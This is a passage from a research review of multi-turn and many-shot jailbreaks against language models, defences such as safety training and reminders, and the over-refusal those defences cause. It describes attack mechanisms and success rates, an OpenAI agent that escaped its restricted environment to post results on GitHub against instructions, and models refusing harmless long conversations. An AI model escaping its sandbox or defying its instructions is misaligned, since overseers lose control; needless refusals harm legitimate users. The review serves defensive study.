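odds of the complying pattern after n examples = starting odds × L^n

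where L says how many times more probable each example is under the complying pattern than under the refusing one. If L is 2 and the starting odds are one to a thousand, the two patterns become equally likely after about ten examples. If training cuts the starting odds to one in a million, this takes about 20. Making the complying pattern a thousand times less likely at the start has only doubled the number of examples the attacker needs.

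Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the harmful pattern still took over. They suggest that developers may use too little computing power for instruction tuning to change more than this starting probability. In small models trained on artificial data, DPO changed what the model had learned about each pattern more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also damaged the pattern that training was meant to favour. Across seven real models, the Bayesian formula and the power law fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline is still unsettled.

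Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), one of whom co-wrote the 2024 study, got the opposite result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts, some of them many-shot attacks followed by a safe reply and others harmless conversations. On three of their four test sets, the trained model's resistance no longer fell as they added bad examples. On the fourth, which came from the same source as part of the training data, it still fell slowly.

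Training also changed the model's behaviour. When replies followed 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, two judge models rated 3–4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97–100% of the trained model's. On one set of harmful questions, training raised the figure from about 55% to 98%.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B |
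| Bad examples per training prompt | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Bad examples per test prompt | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Effect on the slope | Little or none | Flat on three of four test sets |

Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference comes from the format of their training data. In half of their attack prompts, they replaced the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's with invented ones. They write that the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set without those prompts.

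The table suggests that prompt length is another reason. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as the ones they trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within their training range. Ackerman and Panickssery's model may have learned to resist only at the lengths it was trained on, which would still be useful. They roughly estimate, by extrapolation, that attacks on one test set would begin to work at about 256 examples, in a prompt about four times longer than they could test. But length cannot be the whole explanation. Anil and colleagues fitted one slope to short and long prompts together, so if training had removed the decline up to ten examples, that slope should have changed at least somewhat.

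Ackerman and Panickssery's training did little harm to the model's usefulness. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a new task from examples. But in long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20% of the time, apparently mostly because of style.

Training on short escalations also gives some protection against long lists of bad examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested Llama-3.1-8B after training it separately with *MTSA* and with Yan and colleagues' method. Many-shot attacks with 32 examples succeeded 63.5% of the time against the original model, 28.0% after *MTSA* and 25.0% after Yan and colleagues' method. Because these results cover only one length, they cannot show whether training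 changed the initial success rate or how quickly it rises with more examples. The length is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 63.5% as the original model's rate at 64 examples.

### How much is a fictional dialogue like a real one?

In a many-shot attack, the attacker writes the assistant's side of the dialogue. Anil and colleagues point out that ordinary chat applications do not allow this, so the standard attack requires API access. In a real conversation, the attacker has to get every bad reply from the model itself. If an AI tutor never makes a first concession, no bad examples accumulate in the conversation, however long the student keeps trying.

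The n in the power law therefore counts bad replies, and most turns in a gradual escalation contain none. If the tutor makes one improper concession every 20 turns, n is 10 after 200 turns. With the invented values above, its resistance would still be about 2.5. A developer who used the number of turns as n would expect resistance to collapse much faster.

Real concessions might also weaken a model's resistance more than fictional ones. Anil and colleagues shuffled unrelated questions, whereas each step of an escalation builds on the one before. In their experiments, examples of discrimination alone did not make the model help with deception, but a varied mixture of other topics did. Confirming a line of working is much closer to giving the final answer than discrimination is to deception, so a few concessions on the same problem could weaken the tutor's resistance more than dozens of unrelated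 examples. The effective-horizon experiments also suggest that recent turns often account for much of an attack's effect. Nobody seems to have fitted a power law to concessions that a defender actually made.

Some evidence suggests that the two situations share a mechanism. In the earlier probe study, putting a whole Crescendo conversation into one user message hardly changed how the model represented the final reply. Chen and colleagues found a similar shift in many-shot prompts when they added more and more bad examples before the same harmful request. In a two-dimensional summary of the model's activations, the request moved step by step from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones, which it reached by 16 examples.

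Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that a long context can by itself weaken refusals in some models, even when all of its content is harmless. Jordan's experiment seems to conflict with this, because a neutral exchange made models less compliant, but it tested only one short exchange.

### Does drift level off?

Under the power law with no floor, resistance would keep falling as long as bad examples accumulate. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that models' drift from their instructions levels off instead.

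At each turn, they compare the test model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the original goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, D, measures how far the test model has drifted. They then fit the change from one turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b · D_t + noise

This a is unrelated to the slope of the power law. If b is negative, divergence tends to grow when it is below −a/b and shrink when it is above. Dongre and colleagues call this value the equilibrium. With a = 6 and b = −0.3, the equilibrium is 20, so a model that starts at a divergence of 10 moves to 13, 15.1, and 16.6, approaching 20 in ever smaller steps.

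Two experiments tested this. In one, models had to answer in three formal bullet points while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as asking for a more conversational tone. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated equilibrium divergence for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, though in some cases the drift resumed after the reminder.

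The conversations lasted only eight to ten turns, so they don't show what happens after 50 or 100. The fitted equation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can give an equilibrium when none exists. If divergence actually rose by half a point every turn, plus random noise, a reading that was unusually high because of noise would usually be followed by a lower one. That would make b negative, and the formula would then give an equilibrium. The flat curves are better evidence, but only for the turns they cover.

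A flat stretch would not rule out the power law either, because late in a conversation a slow decline and a plateau look almost the same over ten turns. With the invented values above, going from 64 to 67 bad examples lowers resistance only from 1.00 to 0.98.

The two studies also measure different things. Dongre and colleagues study *context drift*, in which a model loses track of relevant information, and distinguish it from *alignment drift*, in which the model departs from its intended values or policies. Their measure would also miss any drift that the reference model shared. A model's adherence to a formatting rule could plausibly weaken for a few turns and then level off. A persuader who wins a new concession every few turns keeps changing the situation, so there is less reason to expect the drift to level off.

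### What the companies report

Companies see much longer conversations than those in published experiments. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI published no failure rate. The admission matters because it concerns people in distress, who were not using an attack strategy.

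Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It does not report how long the conversations were.

The next update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), covers risks that only become clear over time, when an earlier message changes the meaning of a later request. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but gave no starting rates. If the model had responded safely half the time, a relative improvement of 50% would bring it to 75%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would bring it to 100%. The results show that safety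 in long conversations can improve considerably, but they don't show how much risk remains.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal AI agent that worked on its own for long periods and sometimes ignored its instructions. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but the task's documentation asked for them to be published on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published them on GitHub. OpenAI had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. When it trained this model specifically to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

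This supports the idea that some failures happen because instructions fade, and it suggests a remedy for the tutor, whose rule appears only at the start of its context. Similarly, in *DIAL*, adding unrelated earlier turns to the training data stopped an instruction's effect from weakening over ten turns. But OpenAI gives no figures for its training, and nobody was trying to talk the agent out of its instructions. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's work and can pause the agent, so the safer behaviour after the model returned to use did not come from training alone.

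Anthropic has published more detailed numbers for models it has since replaced. It tested how often Claude responded appropriately on suicide and self-harm in three settings: single messages with a clear risk, simulated conversations of several turns, and real conversations that an older Claude model had begun. In the third setting, the newer model took over partway through the conversation, as in Anthropic's test of relationship advice.

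| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Recovery in the middle of a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models perform almost identically on single messages, but in the recovery test the best does two and a half times as well as the worst. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed nearly all of the improvement between these models. The rows use different cases and standards, so the drop from one row to the next does not measure the effect of conversation length.

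The recovery test resembles the late stage of a gradual escalation, because the model has to change course after replies that it treats as its own. It also shows that a model can learn to recover from one kind of mistake but not another. In a similar Anthropic test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for self-harm. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which users could find excessive, and says it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

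Oddly, Opus 4.5 did very well when another Claude model tested it for sycophancy over dozens of exchanges from the start. A model that is good at avoiding a bad pattern can therefore still be poor at leaving one. A developer should test the tutor both from the first turn and from the middle of conversations in which it has already given too much away. Such tests would be especially informative after training on data with few concessions.

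### Training, reminders and summaries

A model that behaves well in the 100th turn may do so because of its training or because the developer added something to its context. Anthropic ran its self-harm tests without Claude's usual system prompt, so the differences in the table reflect the models themselves. OpenAI's May 2026 update combined new training with added notes, and its published results do not separate their effects.

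Chen and colleagues compared training with reminders. Their reminder is one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal, which they add after the user's latest message. It cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to 4.2%, compared with 25–28% after training on multi-turn attacks. It also cut Crescendo's success rate from 77.0% to zero, compared with 31–35% after training. With the reminder, the many-shot rate stayed at about 4% or below with up to 256 bad examples in the context.

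The reminder also caused fewer unnecessary refusals than training with Yan and colleagues' method. The untrained model refused 9.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts without the reminder and 9.2% with it. The trained model refused 28.0%.

The reminder's effect depended almost entirely on its position. Many-shot attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time when it was at the start of the context and 42.5% when it was in the middle. Anil and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in Claude 2.0 with 205 bad examples. Examples of refusals placed before the prompt cut the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings placed both before and after it cut the rate to 2%. An instruction at the start gets further away as the conversation grows, but software can keep a reminder recent by inserting it before every reply.

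Training is still useful despite these results. A reminder that shows a refusal works because the model has already learned to refuse, and it helps only where the developer controls the input. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the reminder out, which takes less effort than undoing safety training. A standard example of refusing a dangerous request may also do little for the tutor, because giving final answers is harmless in most other settings. The tutor would need a reminder about final answers, and the right reminder is harder to write when the user is trying to change the model's opinion. Anthropic has used reminders in long Claude conversations, where their effect on harmless users matters as much as their effect on attackers.

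To find out what training adds, a developer could train one copy of a model on five-turn conversations and another on fifty-turn ones, then test both at 200 turns with and without a reminder. None of these studies has done this. The closest evidence, from Ackerman and Panickssery, concerns fictional dialogues.

OpenAI's safety summaries serve a different purpose from training or reminders. They are short factual notes, written by a separate model, about signs of serious risk in a user's earlier chats. ChatGPT sees them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports that safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes that could mislead the model about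 a user.

Unlike a reminder, which repeats a rule, a summary supplies facts that are missing from the current conversation. If a pupil spent yesterday trying to extract final answers and opens a new chat today, the tutor can't know this from its training, but it could learn it from a summary. It would then read the pupil's first friendly message differently, even if the pupil now only wants a hint.

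## Does the training make models suspicious of harmless long conversations?

Most methods that make a model harder to persuade also make it refuse more harmless requests. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from single-message tests, so it shows little about over-suspicion, where the earlier conversation makes the model overly cautious.

A novelist writing a murder mystery might ask how a Victorian pharmacist ran his shop, then which of his medicines were dangerous, then what a doctor of the time would notice about a poisoned guest. A nurse might ask for the usual dose of a drug, then how it interacts with another drug, then what dose is dangerous. Both conversations move from the general to the specific, as a Crescendo attack does, but only because people ask more specific questions as they learn.

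### How a model could learn suspicion

Training reinforces whatever behavior earns the model reward. If every training conversation longer than four turns ends in an attack, the model can score perfectly by refusing after the fourth turn. If only attackers compliment the model or narrow their questions step by step, it learns to treat those habits as reasons to refuse too.

The data need not be that lopsided. Suppose a share h of the training conversations are attacks, and the defender earns 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Suppose also that some feature, such as a compliment, is L times as common in attacks as in harmless conversations. A defender that had nothing else to go on would earn most by refusing whenever

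L > (1 − h) / h

With equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, the threshold is 1, so the model does better by refusing on the slightest evidence of an attack. With nine harmless conversations for every attack, the threshold is 9. If one real conversation in a thousand is an attack, the threshold is 999. A developer would want a lower threshold than that, because helping with something dangerous is worse than annoying a nurse by refusing a harmless request, but probably not as low as 1. Real defenders also read what the user wrote, so this calculation only roughly describes the incentive that training creates.

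To measure over-suspicion, a developer could take a harmless message m and compare

P(refuse m after a long conversation) − P(refuse m on its own)

Suppose a model refuses the nurse's last question 30% of the time when she asks it after her earlier questions, but only 5% of the time when she asks it straight away. The earlier conversation has raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points. If the model refuses 30% of the time in both cases, it is reacting to the topic rather than the conversation. Nobody seems to have published the difference between these two rates for a model trained to resist gradual persuasion.

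### The cost on single messages

Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, and XSB, a similar set of 340. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, XSB | Qwen3-8B, XSTest | Qwen3-8B, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 10.0 | 30.0 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 14.0 | 45.6 | 17.6 | 40.9 |
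| Preference pairs (DPO) | 10.4 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| MTSA | 10.8 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 53.5 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 8.4 | 33.2 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| X-Boundary | 16.8 | 50.3 | 18.8 | 49.1 |
| Decision format, instructions only | 8.0 | 33.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Decision format, rule reward | 20.4 | 54.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Decision format, judge reward | 21.6 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

Both models trained with the rule reward refuse more than half of the XSB prompts. The increases over the untrained models are well outside the margin of error, and Ma and colleagues call them a real drawback. Part of Qwen's increase comes from telling it to assess the user and state a decision, which doubles its refusals on XSTest before training.

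A safer model doesn't always refuse more. On Qwen, MTSA has a lower average safe rate than the rule reward but refuses more XSTest prompts. The judge reward is slightly safer than Yan and colleagues' method and refuses slightly less often.

The contrastive-erasure *TRACE* shows the trade-off within one method. Its penalty on large gradients has a setting called the radius, and its developers tried several values on Llama-3.1-8B:

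| Penalty radius | Average attack success rate | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| 0.05 | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 22.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 47.5% |

The smallest radius already provides most of the protection. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 stops another 2% of attacks but doubles the refusals. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changes between those two settings (66.5% and 66.2%), so a developer who tested only the model's abilities would miss the increase in refusals.

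Models trained on the datasets described earlier also fully comply with fewer harmless prompts. Miah and colleagues, who developed *TRACE*, a defence that reasons about the course of a conversation, tested several defences on PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B without defence training complied fully with 93.2% of them. A model trained on XGuard-Train complied with 83.3%, one trained on the Red Queen data with 71.1%, and STAIR, an earlier defence that reasons before it answers, with only 44.1%.

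These figures are comparable only within a paper. The same untrained Llama refuses 10.0% of XSTest in one study and 5.5% in another.

### Tests with more than one message

The refusal and compliance figures so far all come from single prompts with no earlier conversation. A model could pass XSTest and still refuse the novelist in the tenth turn. It could also do badly on XSTest because it reacts to words like "kill", without being suspicious of harmless long conversations.

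Ma and colleagues ran one test of harmless conversations, MT-Bench, which scores the quality of replies from 1 to 10. Llama scored 6.20 before any change, 5.61 with the instructions alone and 5.86 after training with the rule reward. The instructions may therefore have lowered the quality of ordinary conversations, but training with the rule reward didn't lower it further. Training with the judge reward lowered the score from 5.81 to 5.21. MT-Bench is a weak test of suspicion because it measures general quality and most of its tasks are far from sensitive topics.

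Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built a multi-turn companion to XSB, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. In one scenario, a student debates controversial questions for an ethics course. Each prompt is harmless within its scenario, though many would be alarming outside it. Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, refused about 70% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 complied just over 60% of the time. On the single-message prompts, Qwen2-VL had refused about 27%, wholly or partly, and DeepSeek-R1 about 4%. (One passage in the paper gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, which is its rate on role-play prompts alone.)

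Yuan and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is worse over several turns, but their set-up allows another explanation. The model receives the scenario only in the first turn, and after that it receives the new prompt and, at most, its own last four replies. By the sixth turn, it no longer has the sentence explaining that this is an ethics course and can only infer it from its earlier replies. Some of the refusals may therefore be sensible responses to an alarming question without context. The 20 prompts are also independent of each other, so the conversation doesn't build from one turn to the next. The test measures whether a model can use context, which matters for the novelist, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a long or gradual conversation.

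TurnGate, a blocker from Shen and colleagues, wrongly cut off 22–24% of harmless technical conversations, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of this problem. A defender that writes its own replies might do better.

The developers of contrastive erasure published one conversation in which the user asks what people commonly criticise about political leaders, and the trained model gives a long list. The user then asks which of these criticisms people most often direct at the current president. The model refuses and describes criticism of political leaders as illegal or harmful. The judge counted this as a failed attack because the test had labelled the user's goal (an insulting explanation of the president's stupidity) as one to resist, but the developers call it over-refusal. Mistakes like this raise a defender's safe rate, even though they can count as faults on another measure.

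### Does explaining yourself help?

A model's initial suspicion does less harm if an honest user can correct it. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether users can do this with CarryOnBench, a set of 5,970 simulated conversations averaging four model replies each. Each conversation begins with one of 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course.

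After the first request, the simulated user follows a fixed sequence of moves. In some, the user clarifies the purpose of the request by explaining it, asking again with the purpose made clear, or turning to a related question. In others, the user adds no information and just complains about the refusal, rewords the request, hesitates or says "I see, okay".

To score the replies, Zheng and colleagues made a checklist for each request of what the harmless user needs to know, averaging 18 items, and removed anything that could help someone do harm. A conversation's score is the share of items covered in any reply:

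U = items covered at least once / all items

If the first reply covers 4 of 18 items and the second covers 9, including 3 from the first, the score is 10/18, or 56%. A second judge rates each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a conversation counts as harmful if any reply scores 4 or more.

The results for five of the 14 models were:

| Model | Score after first reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose explained later | Never explained | Harmful at first reply | Harmful after explanation |
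|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

All 14 models became more useful once the user explained the purpose. Thirteen ended up giving more help than when the user stated the purpose at the start, though they also had more replies in which to give it; DeepSeek-V3.1 fell just short. First refusals were therefore mostly reversible, at least in models without special training against gradual persuasion.

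The increase in harmful conversations varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 more than doubled its usefulness while its share of harmful conversations rose by only 4 points, but Qwen3-Next-80B went from about one harmful conversation in ten to two in three. Some of that increase comes from conversation length rather than explanations, since a longer conversation has more chances to contain a bad reply. Qwen3-Next-80B's average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.3 even when the user explained nothing, and to 3.9 when the user gave explanations.

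Replies covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average reply when the user gave an explanation, and 14.9 points more when the user made the request clearer. The explanation raised the harm score by 0.32, less than half the 0.84 increase from the clearer request. Complaining or rewording lowered coverage by 7.1 points without making the replies any safer.

When the user hesitated or said "I see", coverage fell by about 15 points. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models treat a user who pauses as suspicious. A simpler reading is that a user who says "I see, okay" hasn't asked for anything, so a short and harmless reply is natural.

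A harder problem with relying on explanations is that users may lie. Zheng and colleagues know their users are honest because they took the users' purposes from human-checked annotations. A model has no such guarantee, and giving a respectable reason is one of X-Teaming's main tactics. Training a model to trust explanations would help both the real novelist and anyone pretending to be one.

Still, conversations that began with a complete refusal ended with average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3, the same range as those that began with a helpful answer. This weakens the case for suspicion as a precaution, at least when the model later drops its refusal.

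### Harmless conversations in the training data

The most direct remedy is a *benign twin*, a harmless conversation with the same topic, length and structure as an adversarial one. In the maths tutor example, the twin would be a conversation in which the pupil also thanks the tutor, asks for the first step and has it check each line, but ends by asking for another practice problem. The first five turns could be identical, so the tutor would have to read the sixth message to tell the two conversations apart.

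Ma and colleagues matched the harmless conversations in their training data to the attacks in length and form, but over-refusal on XSTest still rose. One likely reason is that the harmless conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of general chat. The model could no longer use length to recognize attacks, but it could still use alarming topics, and XSTest consists of prompts that sound alarming. Ma and colleagues didn't train a version with unmatched conversations, so it is unknown whether the matching kept the model from becoming suspicious of long ones.

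Training on more attacks made the defender better at resisting human testers, but it also refused many more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Adding harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly. If the defender had rated the XSTest prompts as borderline, raising the threshold in the formula above should have made it comply with many of them. The small effect suggests that it gave them a fairly high probability of being harmful. More general chat would not correct that estimate, because general chat contains few requests that sound dangerous.

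To supply such requests, Miah and colleagues took 600 prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, and had a model write up to three earlier turns that escalate towards each one. The nurse's conversation would fit well in this set. The team added these conversations to 2,400 ordinary dialogues and 4,000 attacks, and put all three kinds into every batch of the reinforcement-learning stage.

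The defender's reward directly discourages false suspicion. When a conversation contains no manipulation, the defender earns 1 for listing no signs of it, loses 0.5 for listing one and loses 1 for listing two or more. The signs are also defined narrowly. Ordinary politeness doesn't count as rapport-building, and mentioning a profession counts only if the user is using it as leverage. The defender must also score the innocent explanation before deciding, which should further reduce false suspicion.

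| Stage | Average attack success rate | PHTest answered fully | XSTest answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| After imitation | 29.0% | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

The imitation stage used only attacks and ordinary dialogues, and compliance on PHTest fell by 7.4 points. The next stage introduced the sensitive dialogues. Compliance recovered almost completely, and attacks succeeded even less often. This is the best result on over-refusal in any of these studies. As with the drop in attack success, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new data.

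Miah and colleagues report that the share of attack conversations in which the defender flagged at least one sign of manipulation rose from 4% in the first turn to 85% by the seventh. In harmless conversations it stayed near zero throughout, which is encouraging evidence that length alone doesn't make the defender flag manipulation. However, they describe these conversations only as benign, and the ordinary dialogues in their training data avoid sensitive topics. Conversations like the novelist's and the nurse's would be a harder test. The harmless escalations in the training data also have at most four user messages, so none is as long as many of the attacks.

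Harmless users wait slightly longer for each reply, because the defender first writes about 250 tokens of reasoning in an ordinary conversation.

Yuan and colleagues try to reduce over-refusal without any training. They find the words that triggered a refusal, then rephrase the prompt, tell the model to ignore those words, or shift its attention away from them. This made four Llama models more willing to answer harmless prompts, but it can also weaken their protection against harmful ones. It would do little when a model refuses because the conversation is long, since no single word triggered the refusal.

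### Safe partial answers

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess when it is unsure. A partial answer limits the harm from a wrong guess in either direction. The tutor could explain the method without giving the result, and a model talking to the novelist could describe the dinner scene without naming a dose.

Ma and colleagues allow this through a "safe-redirect" label, which they use with the judge reward. On Qwen, that version refused 16.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 26.4% for the version with two labels. On Llama, it refused slightly more than the two-label version. The two versions' rewards also differ in other ways, so the label may not explain either result. The scoring also gives the defender little reason to use partial answers carefully, because a redirection earns as much as a refusal during an attack. Qwen seems to have used the two interchangeably, switching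 between them 20–30% of the time when the researchers repeatedly sampled its answer to the same harmful request.

Miah and colleagues' defender can choose "caution" when the conversation seems to be heading somewhere harmful but the latest message is still safe to answer. It then covers the topic in general terms. A harmless reply that stays on the topic earns up to 1, with a deduction if it is too short. Borderline content loses 0.5 and a flat refusal loses 1, so the scoring discourages the defender from refusing just because it is suspicious. If the defender misjudged the nurse, she would get a vaguer answer than she wanted, and could say so. The paper doesn't report how the defender would do without this option, so its contribution to the high compliance figures is unknown.

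### A reminder triggered by length

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude became more cautious in long conversations because of an inserted instruction rather than its training. Once a conversation was long enough, Anthropic's software added a block of text called the long-conversation reminder. The reminder, parts of which Fitzgerald quotes in *The Long Conversation Problem*, told Claude not to open with praise, to examine the user's theories critically, and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality.

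Anthropic says it shapes Claude's behaviour in sensitive conversations with a system prompt, which Claude sees before the conversation starts, and with reinforcement learning. The reminder came during the conversation. According to a Claude system prompt quoted by Codependent AI, a personal blog, the reminder exists "to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations", and Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message.

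That aim is reasonable, because instructions do lose influence over a long conversation. Chen and colleagues found that a reminder works far better after the latest message than at the start. But their reminder showed the model refusing a harmful request, so it has little bearing on harmless ones. The instruction to look for mental illness applied to everyone who had talked for long enough, whatever the topic.

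Users could read the reminder text in Claude's displayed reasoning, and some were upset by it. Fitzgerald describes Claude changing from warm to cold and critical halfway through a piece of work, and people wondering whether Claude thought they were ill. One user complained that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders, "essentially making Claude unusable for extended conversation". Fitzgerald's article is an angry opinion piece based on individual complaints, and it doesn't show how many users had the same experience or how many the reminder helped.

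Fitzgerald wants safety measures moved into training, where users wouldn't see them. Users would no longer be insulted by reading the inserted instruction, but a model trained to be wary of long conversations would treat them just as coldly, and they would have no text to cite. An inserted instruction is also much easier to withdraw than trained behavior.

The next year, Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported a milder version of the problem. Noqta (2026), a less established source, mentions hundreds of complaints, including some from people Claude had told to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning. It attributes the habit to wellbeing instructions in the system prompt, which it says the long-conversation reminder repeats after a certain number of tokens. Anthropic's Sam McAllister called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models.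 Anthropic could have edited the reminder without waiting for a new model, so McAllister's answer suggests that training was at least part of the cause.

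## How reliable are the reported results?

Llama-3.1-8B trained with Ma and colleagues' rule reward resisted 98.8% of automated attacks like those in its training data, but only 58.5% of attacks written by people. Changing the number of attempts, the judge, or the settings of the competing methods can change such figures just as much.

### When the attacker cannot react

Ma and colleagues test their defenders by replaying scripted messages, and they list adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Replay takes little compute and gives every defender the same messages, but it can overstate resistance. Suppose the trained maths tutor answers the third message by asking the pupil to explain a line instead of confirming it. The scripted pupil's next message still appeals to a confirmation the tutor never gave, so the tutor can easily decline. A real pupil would read the reply and try something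 else. The more training changes the defender's early replies, the worse an old script fits, so the safe rate can rise partly because the test has become easier.

Ren and colleagues' attack was only somewhat more successful when the attacker could revise refused messages, but the models in that experiment had no special training against multi-turn attacks. Revision could help more against a trained model, because its replies differ more from those the attacker's script was written for.

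*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks, each limited to ten exchanges with the target and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. An attempt counted as a success only if three judges agreed. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message after reading the last reply, did best on all four target models. On GPT-5, Crescendo succeeded 18.3% of the time and X-Teaming 25.2%, compared with 7.6–11.3% for the other three, which plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. The attacks differ in other ways too, but Crescendo's success rate also fell substantially when the researchers replaced only its message writer with one from another attack.

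Some defences work only against single-message attacks. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that safety instructions in the prompt, and a method that pushes the model's activations towards refusal, held up reasonably well against attackers who tried many versions of one message. Neither did well against two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and the one by Ren and colleagues. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more broadly that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

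The number of attempts matters even when the attacker cannot adapt. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed the human-written attacks against an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 51.2% succeeded on the first try and 81.4% at least once in ten tries. The messages were identical each time, so the increase came only from random variation in the model's replies. A safe rate based on one try per conversation is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model is when a user can press "regenerate".

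Allowing more exchanges can also change which attack looks most dangerous. With up to 50 exchanges, X-Teaming succeeded 56.6% of the time against GPT-5, according to its own judge, compared with 31.8% with ten. Crescendo stayed at about 24% in both settings.

### Attacks written by people

Llama trained with the judge reward did better on the human-written set, with a safe rate of 71.1%, but that was far below its 96.9% on the automated attacks closest to its training data. The margins of error on the human-written set are about four points, so chance cannot explain the gap for either reward.

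*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists the seven tactics in the set, which include echoing and breaking up a hidden intention. Ma and colleagues' training data contained automated versions of both. The defenders had therefore been trained on some tactics that people used successfully, but they still failed far more often when people wrote the messages. Length may have contributed, since the human conversations run from 2 to 34 turns and the training conversations had at most seven.

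Even 58.5% is probably an optimistic estimate of resistance to people. The testers wrote the replayed messages in 2024 for use against other defences, so they could not adapt them to this one. Given half an hour with the trained Llama, the same testers could look for its particular weaknesses.

### Judges disagree

Ma and colleagues compared seven sources of verdicts on 3,738 conversations with their trained Qwen3-8B. Six were judge models, which saw the defender's reply but not its stated decision. The seventh was the decision itself. For each pair of sources they calculated the *phi coefficient*:

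φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

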